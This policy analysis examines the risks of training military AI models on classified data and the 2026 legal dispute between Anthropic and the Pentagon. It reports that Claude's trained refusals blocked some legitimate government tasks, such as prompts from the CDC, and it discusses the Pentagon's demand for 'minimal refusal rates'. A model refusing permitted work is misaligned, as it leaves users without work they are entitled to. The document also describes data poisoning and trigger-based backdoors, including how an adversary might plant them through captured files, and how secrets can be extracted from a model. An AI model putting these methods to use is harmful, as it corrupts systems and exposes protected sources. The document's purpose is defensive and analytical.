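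Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found that models also memorise a passage better when the rest of the dataset is smaller. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same invented biographies and other test passages mixed in. With just 16 copies of a biography in the training data, an attacker who already knew most of it could get the missing details out of an 8-billion-parameter model nearly every time. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

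Timing also mattered. The final model had forgotten the passages if they appeared only in the first quarter of training, but memorised more than usual if they appeared only in the last quarter. Tuning a commercial model on classified files is risky both because the files form a small dataset and because they come last. A developer could reduce the risk by mixing in a lot of unclassified text or continuing with public text afterwards, but the model might then lose some of the knowledge the Pentagon wanted it to gain.

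Deleting duplicate reports is not enough to stop a model from revealing their contents. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies, and the models still revealed the facts. When the biographies were repeated many times, an attacker who knew only a name did better against the larger model if it was trained on reworded text than if it was trained on exact copies. Ten officers who describe the same source in their own words may therefore expose that source as much as ten copies of one report would.

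A model is unlikely to memorise a fact that appears in only one report, but it also cannot work that fact out from general patterns, so a correct answer must have come from memory. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which outsiders recovered hundreds of passages from a language model, including rare and sensitive ones. It also cites evidence that, among similar languages, models memorise more text from the less common ones. Intercepts in a minor language might therefore need more protection than English reports.

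Large commercial models leak too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered near-verbatim text from books. However, a careless test can overstate the problem. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that a capable model sometimes reproduces a passage by copying text from the tester's prompt, and does so equally often with passages it never trained on. If the Pentagon audits a model for leaks, it should also test decoy reports that the developers kept out of training.

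### Harmless records that add up to a secret

Some information is secret only in bulk. Suppose a battalion has 40 mine-clearing robots, and its mechanics log every repair on an unclassified system. One entry records that robot 17 got a new left track after 212 hours of use. The army could give that entry to a developer without harm, but an outsider could learn much more from a year of entries.

| Pattern in the logs | What it reveals |
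|---|---|
| Fourteen robots are waiting for the same track | Only 26 of the 40 are ready for use |
| Weekly operating hours double in March | The unit is preparing for something |
| Mechanics report salt corrosion and order cold-weather grease | The unit has moved to a northern coast |
| Spare parts start going to a different depot | Roughly where on the coast it is |

Unclassified facts can reveal a secret when they are combined. Security specialists call this the aggregation problem, and it is older than language models. In 2018 an Australian student noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan. US rules let officials classify a collection of facts that reveals a secret, even if each fact is unclassified. AI makes the problem worse because a model can search thousands of dull records that no human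 analyst would have time to read.

The Pentagon has started to withdraw public information for this reason. On 30 July 2026, its director of weapons testing, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to Kurs' *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*. The reports described how well weapons worked and where their maintenance fell short (Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg). Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that an official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

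Critics suspect that the Pentagon also wanted less scrutiny. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that every report was unclassified and that the law requires the office to publish them. *Final Letter on GAO review of DOTE* (2026), from Warren's office, calls the removal an apparent attempt to avoid disclosing what the public needs to know. Removing the reports probably did little for security. Rivals had had years to copy them, and on 17 August the watchdog group POGO found that the Pentagon had removed only the links and left the reports on its website. POGO then published them.

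Training data can also reveal secrets when individually harmless records are combined. Limiting the model to retrieving records the user is cleared to see does not prevent this, because the user can ask the model what those records reveal together. Reviewers therefore have to judge what the whole dataset would reveal, both alone and alongside earlier releases. For the robot logs, they could remove unit names, depots and calendar dates but keep the operating hours. A developer predicting when a robot's track will fail needs to know how long it ran, and perhaps on what kind of ground, but not which battalion it belonged to.

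### Data that an enemy has tampered with

Training can also let false information into a model. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data to make the model misbehave later. The attacker often wants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

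In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the number of documents needed to poison a model is nearly constant, regardless of the model's size. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

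Poisoning the training data with 100 documents did not work, but 250 documents worked at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The larger models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. Wei and colleagues recommend adding clean data to reduce memorisation, but it evidently does much less against poisoning.

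Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and no one knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a subtler backdoor or a much larger model. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned already trained models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In another of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

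Developers want data from a war zone partly because it shows what the enemy says and does, which gives the enemy a chance to shape it. An army collects intercepted messages, social media posts and files from captured computers, and a single captured laptop could easily contain more than 250 documents. If analysts put all of this material into a training set, the army's next model may be trained partly on text the enemy wrote.

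Drone footage is harder to poison. The enemy can choose what the camera sees, but it would also have to fool the army's own staff, who usually write the labels, for instance with decoy vehicles. Souly and colleagues tested only text, so their figure of 250 does not apply to images. If it did, an enemy would need to corrupt 250 of the 5 million frames in Ukraine's Avengers collection, or one in 20,000. The enemy could then easily set off the backdoor by painting the trigger on its trucks.

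An army can reduce the danger by recording where each item came from, limiting how many items it accepts from any one captured source, and having a second team check a sample of the labels. It should keep these records after training so that, if a source turns out to be false, it can find which models were trained on it.

### Separate models

The most dependable way to keep B's secrets from A's analysts is to give each programme its own model. But people hold different combinations of clearances, and the cost rises quickly if each combination needs a separate model. Ten programmes allow 1,023 combinations, and every model would need retraining whenever the agency moved to a new version.

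Adapters would let the agency do this with fewer resources. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The agency could run one ordinary model for everyone and load A's adapter for people cleared for A. Each adapter would be as secret as the reports used to train it, and the agency should not assume that a small one is harmless. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that LoRA, the common type of adapter, stores 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight. In the paper's experiments, an adapter with 1.15 million weights, trained for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stored about 2.3 million bits, the equivalent of 48,000 words of plain text.

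Separate adapters also lose one advantage of a single model, the ability to link information across programmes. A model trained on both programmes might learn that submarines leave port late whenever a certain part is scarce. Neither adapter would learn this, because neither was trained on both sets of reports.

### Retrieval and filtering

Retrieval keeps the reports out of the model's weights, so the agency can withdraw one at any time. It still depends on someone setting permissions correctly, and auditors have found weaknesses in how the Pentagon's data platform does this.

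Some researchers want to add mathematical protection to retrieval, in case its search results reveal what is in the library. So far, strong protection has made answers much less accurate. *ScoreShield* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy rose from about 46% without retrieval to 55% with it. Adding strong protection cut accuracy to 39%, while very weak protection left it at 55%.

Filtering means removing secrets before training or blocking them in the model's answers. It works for secrets that software can recognise, such as coordinates and phone numbers, but not for those made up of ordinary words, like the cracked pump seal. Developers also cannot easily find the few records most likely to leak. Noor and colleagues tried three standard scores meant to detect memorisation. Given one item that leaked and one that did not, the best score identified the leaked one 69% of the time, compared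 with 50% for guessing.

The AI classification trial that Lawrence describes could help with filtering by labelling far more records than people can. But the filter would be only as accurate as those labels, and an error that reaches the training set is much harder to correct than one in a filing system.

### Synthetic data and learning from scores

An agency can also train a model on invented reports that resemble the real ones. If experts write them from general knowledge, no secrets leak, but the model learns only what the experts thought to include. If another model writes them after training on the real reports, it may copy real names and events into the invented ones. The results with reworded biographies suggest this risk, since the new wording did not hide the facts.

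A more promising idea is to train the model with reinforcement learning. Ordinary tuning shows the model the correct answer and adjusts its weights to reproduce it, while reinforcement learning only gives the model a score for its own attempt. Tan and colleagues planted short secrets in the answers to a training task. With ordinary tuning, the model stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. With reinforcement learning, it stored none, because it hardly ever guessed a secret and so never got a reward for one.

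This method would suit some defence work. For example, a model that diagnoses helicopter faults could guess which part had failed and learn only whether it was right. But the method would not teach a model facts it could never have guessed. Tan and colleagues also tried it only on simple tasks. If the model learns to reproduce the questions, it can still leak any secrets they contain.

### Differential privacy

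Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The idea is to train a model in such a way that it would have turned out almost the same without any one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

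| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | The training method, which includes some randomness |
| D and D′ | Two datasets that are the same except that one record is missing from one of them |
| M(D) | The model that results from training on D |
| S | Any group of possible models, such as all those that would reveal a certain name |
| Pr | Probability, over the randomness in training |
| e | The constant 2.718… |
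| ε (epsilon) | The privacy budget: the smaller it is, the less one record can change the result |
| δ (delta) | A small extra probability that the main limit does not cover |

For example, suppose a model trained without a particular report would still name the source one time in a thousand, by luck. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so adding the report can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a thousand, plus δ. With ε = 5, the limit is about 148 in a thousand, plus δ, which would give a source little reassurance.

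Developers usually prevent a model from exposing secret data by changing how it learns from each example. The computer calculates how each example would change the model's weights and scales down any change above a set size, which is called clipping. It then sums the changes from many examples and adds random noise so that no single example stands out. Noor and colleagues found that clipping alone was unreliable. It delayed leaks in two models, but with clipping Gemma 3 leaked 83% of the items that appeared fifty times, compared with 62% without it.

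*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known language model of this kind, a Google model with a billion parameters, trained from the start with ε of at most 2 and a tiny δ. The researchers tested it on about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorisation. But the protection made it much less accurate than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size.

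| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not given |

Sinha and colleagues say that private training now gives results comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer training method also accounts for part of the gap. The largest loss was in factual recall, as one would expect from a method that stops a model from relying on individual documents.

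Later studies found similar drawbacks. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares how much of the models' writing is factually correct. VaultGemma scored 43% on AI topics and 40% on science, while Gemma 3 scored 52% and 50%.

Noor and colleagues added differential privacy when tuning existing models, which is closer to the defence case. With ε = 5, the models reproduced none of the planted items in 9,600 attempts, even those that appeared fifty times in the tuning data. But accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47% for Llama and from 87% to 74% for Gemma 2. VaultGemma fell from 54% to 32%, about the same as guessing among the three answers. The researchers kept the other training settings the same for a fair comparison, so settings chosen for private training might have reduced accuracy less.

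Private initial training does not protect data that a customer adds later. VaultGemma was also tuned without the noise, and it leaked 46% of the items that appeared fifty times.

Noise does less damage when it is spread over more examples. VaultGemma was trained with about 518,000 sequences of text for every update to its weights. An army with 200,000 reports could not fill a single update of that size, so it would have to accept more noise or weaker privacy.

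The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies, ε rises from 2 to 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million, so the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. Noor and colleagues' repeated items stayed hidden in practice, though without a mathematical guarantee.

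An agency could protect a source properly by treating everything about that source as a single record. It could not usefully do the same for a whole programme, because the model would have to turn out almost the same without any of B's reports, leaving no reason to train on them. Differential privacy therefore suits data in which many records show the same pattern and each contains its own small secret, such as repair reports from thousands of vehicles. It is very poorly suited to a programme whose existence is secret.

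### Leaks inside the Pentagon and leaks outside it

People who know the intelligence agencies worry more about secrets reaching staff who aren't cleared to see them than about secrets reaching the public. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, thinks a model trained on classified data is unlikely to leak to the public, because the Pentagon would keep it for military use. But if the whole department shared one model, people would learn things above their clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

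Two former CIA analysts told German much the same. Brian Raymond, who runs the retrieval company Unstructured, said that if every analyst's AI assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Emily Harding of CSIS called the problem a catch-22, because a model that learns too little cannot do its job, but one that learns enough "knows too much".

Officials have said more about outsiders than about insiders. The safeguards in the enclave plan, as The Decoder summarises them, would stop a developer from taking the files, but they would not stop a programme's reports from reaching the wrong analyst. Henninger's office was likewise concerned about foreign adversaries when it withdrew the weapons reports.

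A leak inside the Pentagon usually does less harm than one outside, because the person who learns the secret has a clearance and a duty to keep it. But internal leaks could happen every day without anyone noticing, and each one adds to the number of people who might pass the secret on. (Someone could also steal the model's weights, which would put everything it had memorised at risk.) In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting classified documents on the chat platform Discord. Computer records helped to show which documents he had opened. If he had instead questioned a model trained on those documents, the records could have shown his questions and the model's answers, but not which documents the answers came from.

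## Who decides what a military model may be used for

Suppose an analyst on a classified network has a year of purchased phone-location records for an American city and asks a model to name everyone who attended two recent protests. The developer could have trained the model to refuse this request, installed a filter to catch it, or required the Pentagon to agree in the contract not to make it. Congress could have outlawed the search, and the defence secretary could have forbidden it in a directive. Some of these safeguards are much weaker on a classified network than in a public chatbot, because the developer may be unable to see how the model is used there.

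| Limit | Who sets it | What becomes of it on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Training that makes the model refuse | The developer | It stays in the weights, though further tuning can weaken it |
| Filters that check requests and answers | Whoever runs the software | They work only if the Pentagon lets someone install and update them |
| Usage policy and contract wording | Both sides | They still bind the Pentagon, but the developer may never learn of a breach |
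| Company staff on site | Both sides | They need clearances and see only the work the military shows them |
| Statutes | Congress | They still apply, though courts seldom see secret uses |
| Directives | The Pentagon | They apply until the Pentagon changes or waives them |

The best public description of these limits in practice comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Once Anthropic hands a finished copy to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before anyone uses it in operations.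 Monitoring software gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything.

Anthropic therefore could not check whether a customer kept its promise to follow the usage policy. That weakens the Pentagon's early warning that Anthropic might switch Claude off mid-operation. It also means the policy alone would not have stopped a determined user.

Refusals that come from training stay with the model wherever it is used. The D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling in the dispute, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), mentions that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

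OpenAI keeps more control through its own cloud filters, but tightening those filters may conflict with President Trump's June directive against unapproved changes to systems that troops depend on.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic's military policy was already looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

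Two episodes added to the Pentagon's distrust. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Later an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports in the court record that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

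Hegseth made the disputed clause general policy on 9 January, when he directed officials in his AI strategy to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

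Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here," but no agreement followed. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

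### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws. Anthropic sued on 9 March in both of the courts that could hear the resulting cases.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" it |
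| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of government information technology |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, the government argued that Anthropic's hostile public statements and its questions about the operation raised the risk that the company would poison a later version of Claude if it did not get its way. The government asked the court to defer to the Pentagon's judgement on such risks. It also denied punishing Anthropic for its opinions, arguing that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if the company had silently refused the clause.

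Judge Lin rejected these arguments. Section 3252 is about covert acts by an adversary, and openly refusing a contract term is not covert. Lin also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violates the First Amendment. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force for years, and in that time the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Michael wrote the memo justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth announced it. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

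The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained to Congress why milder measures would not work. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so while he was negotiating the contract. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

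The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing the active military conflict. In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld it. They read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.) On this reading a supplier's motive does not matter, and Anthropic fits the definition because it controls how Claude behaves and declines to allow some uses.

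Anthropic had pointed out that it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that the company reshapes Claude's behaviour with each new version, and Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the Pentagon cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". The judges also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. They found that late notice had not harmed Anthropic, because the company had since put its case to the Pentagon and lost. On free speech, they held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on regulation.

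Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" to mean deceptive and subversive acts, because in the statute it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that Congress's discussions of the law do not fit the majority's dictionary reading. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

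Both rulings can stand because they interpret different statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the rulings conflict on why the Pentagon acted. Lin attributed its actions to Anthropic's public statements, while the majority thought the Pentagon acted because of what the company had refused to sign.

The majority's definition is also hard to limit to Anthropic. Other frontier developers train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI runs filters it can change while the military is using its model. If refusing to allow a lawful use counts as manipulation, OpenAI could fit the definition at least as well as Anthropic did. The government can reply that the secretary must also find an exclusion necessary for national security, which would be harder to justify for a company that had accepted all lawful uses, but OpenAI would then depend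 largely on the secretary's judgement for protection.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the government's best practical argument, which is that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. A commander planning a raid does need to know whether the software will work, but this is mainly a reason not to buy it. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government told the California court that ordinary purchasing decisions would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin thought existing procurement rules could do so, and whether a designation is needed depends largely on that narrow point.

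On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has overturned rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. When Lin ruled, the government was expected to appeal that decision as well (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

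The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, but its contractors can still do other business with Anthropic. Justice Department lawyers said that even under the Section 3252 designation, a contractor could use Claude for civilian work or as a tool for writing military software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. These assurances do not stop the Pentagon from forbidding such use in some other way.

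### OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic. Both companies say they rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but their terms work differently.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
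| General rule | Any use that the policy does not forbid | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Americans' data | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Intelligence work | Allows analysis of foreign intelligence | Excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, without a new agreement |
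| Enforcement | The contract alone, apart from what training makes Claude refuse | Cloud-only use, OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff |
| If the law or Pentagon policy changes | The two bans stay | The standards in force at signing still apply, according to OpenAI |

Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare applies whatever the law says, while OpenAI's applies only where some rule already requires human control. The Pentagon writes many of those rules. OpenAI says its contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing. However, the clauses it has published give an edition date for only one rule, the directive on autonomous weapons, and they do so in a sentence about testing. They cite the surveillance laws by their ordinary titles, such as the National Security Act of 1947, which would not by themselves exclude later amendments.

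The surveillance clause has gaps too. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, points to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", which could leave incidental tracking outside the ban. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military would have acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans without deliberately tracking any of them. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching it afterwards. On that view, the analyst looking for protesters might not be conducting surveillance, because someone else had already bought the records. The clause does ban "use" of purchased data for tracking, so OpenAI could argue that it covers the analyst's search.

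Laperruque calls the exclusion of the intelligence agencies meaningful but asks what happens in a joint task force, or when an agency gets another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it. OpenAI could close this gap by basing the exclusion on who a request is for as well as who employs the user.

OpenAI's prohibitions are thus narrower than Anthropic's, but it is better able to notice a breach. If it finds one, it can end the contract. That is a drastic response to a single improper search, and a company that did it might now have to worry about a supply-chain designation.

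### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also wanted a model that refuses fewer requests. A contract document the government released this year defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". The document lists testing and refining these models among OpenAI's tasks, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

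OpenAI says it never agreed to this wording. It says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government's handling of the document makes this hard to check. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days afterwards, the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. A separate paper shows that both sides signed some version of this contract update on 6 February. The agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of the section's text.

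On OpenAI's own account, then, the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals. What OpenAI agreed to instead is not public. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the contract wording comes from the government's own release.)

The phrase could describe something harmless or dangerous. An officer who protects troops from nerve gas has to ask about nerve gas, and a model that refuses is useless for the job. Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". A single refusal rate cannot distinguish between these meanings, so the contract would need to name the kinds of request the model should stop refusing and those it should still refuse.

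### Replacing Claude

The removal of Claude is the best available test of whether the Pentagon depends too much on its AI suppliers. The 180-day period ended at the start of September, and that month Michael said the move of classified work to other models was about 90% complete. He did not say whether he was counting users, programmes or computing time, and the remaining work may be the hardest to move. Still, the Pentagon seems to have replaced the first frontier model it used for classified work in a little over half a year. It has not published the cost.

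Contractors were also affected. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products for the government and had no clear guidance on work that Claude had already helped to produce. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. These accounts come from Anthropic and its supporters, but the government did not dispute that contractors had started to reconsider their use of Claude.

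This suggests that Toh and Mullins are only partly right about dependence. The Pentagon could do without one developer, but it did so by renting from others. The eight companies in the May agreements cannot all replace one another, because several mainly supply chips or data centres. If a cloud provider withdrew, the Pentagon could lose access to more than one model.

Having several suppliers also does little to limit how the Pentagon uses AI. All eight companies agreed to provide their AI for "lawful operational use", so the Pentagon could replace any one of them without accepting stricter terms from another. Competition might produce better limits if a careful company had a much better model than its rivals, but the Pentagon removed Claude even though Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities".

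The Pentagon's success in replacing Claude weakens its argument that Anthropic's refusal was a national security threat. On 24 February Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers. If so, he could have ended the contract and accepted Amodei's repeated offer to help the Pentagon switch. The Pentagon can fairly reply that half a year is a long time during a war, and that it could not know in February how the switch would go.

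### Testing a new model in 30 days

Hegseth wants the Pentagon to have each new model in use within 30 days of its public release. Whether that leaves enough time for testing depends on what the testers have prepared in advance. If they already had 5,000 military questions with agreed answers, one copy of the model, taking ten seconds a question, would finish in about 14 hours, and several copies could finish in a few hours. The testers would then have about four weeks to study the errors.

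Thirty days, which must also cover security checks, is much too short to find out how people work with the model. To learn whether officers catch its mistakes, testers have to recruit officers, train them, run realistic exercises and compare the results with those from the old model. They may also need new test questions, because a model with new abilities can fail in ways the old one didn't.

If three developers each released a new model every two months, the Pentagon would receive 18 a year. With 30 days to test each one, it would have one or two evaluations under way at almost any time.

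A safer rule would set different deadlines for different uses. The Pentagon could give people who draft travel orders a new model within days, while those who plan strikes keep the older version until the exercises are finished. This is technically possible because a deployed copy does not change and the Pentagon controls when it installs the next one.

The deadline also affects who controls the model. The appeals court worried that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour with every version. Replacing models faster gives every developer more chances to do that and the Pentagon less time to notice.

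### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

A contract that defers to Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons is deferring to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. A commander might satisfy it by deciding where and when to release a weapon and what kind of target it may attack, then letting the weapon choose the individual targets.

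Only some autonomous weapons need the senior-level reviews that Toh and Ayoub describe. The reviews take place before development and again before use, and Michael's office takes part in the first. Weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

OpenAI's clause is less protective than it appears. It forbids the model to direct a weapon independently where policy "requires human control", but the directive requires only human judgement, which can be exercised hours before the attack. OpenAI's refusal to put its models on drones may therefore be a stronger safeguard than the clause. The directive's reviews also do not cover a model that recommends targets to an officer, because the officer decides whether to attack. Most current uses of language models in targeting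 are of this kind.

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to report what it is doing. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, and the 2026 act requires notice of waivers. None of these provisions bans a type of weapon. The 2025 act also makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

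Unlike a limit in a contract, a limit in a statute would apply to every supplier, including those that never asked for limits, and a defence secretary could not remove it by changing companies. It would also answer the objection that an unelected company executive is making military policy. But Congress moves slowly, and a ban written for today's models might be badly out of date within a few years.

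### What would show that a contract limit works

So far the public evidence consists mainly of promises. The most useful addition would be a log that someone outside the chain of command can read. Claude Gov already records risk scores, so the Pentagon's inspector general could sample the high-scoring prompts, check what the users were doing, and publish the number of breaches without describing any operation. The contract would have to give the inspector general that right and forbid the operator from deleting the log early.

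Testers could also check the limits directly by having cleared staff pose as ordinary users and send, say, 200 forbidden requests over several months, mixed with similar-looking legitimate ones. They would count how many forbidden requests the model refused, how many the filters caught, and how many reached a person who acted on them. They should also count the legitimate requests that the system wrongly blocked, because commanders have good reason to care about those.

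A published case of a refused use would be even stronger evidence. It could omit the place and the unit, and include only the fact that an office requested a use the contract forbids, who stopped it, and whether the office then did the same work with another company's model. If the office did, the contract would have kept the supplier out of that work without protecting anyone else.

Whether the supplier kept its contract after refusing would matter as much as the refusal. Anthropic lost its place on the Pentagon's networks over two restrictions that, as far as is publicly known, had never blocked a military operation. Once one company has enforced its limits and kept its contract, others will find it easier to enforce theirs.

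## What government involvement does to the security of frontier AI work

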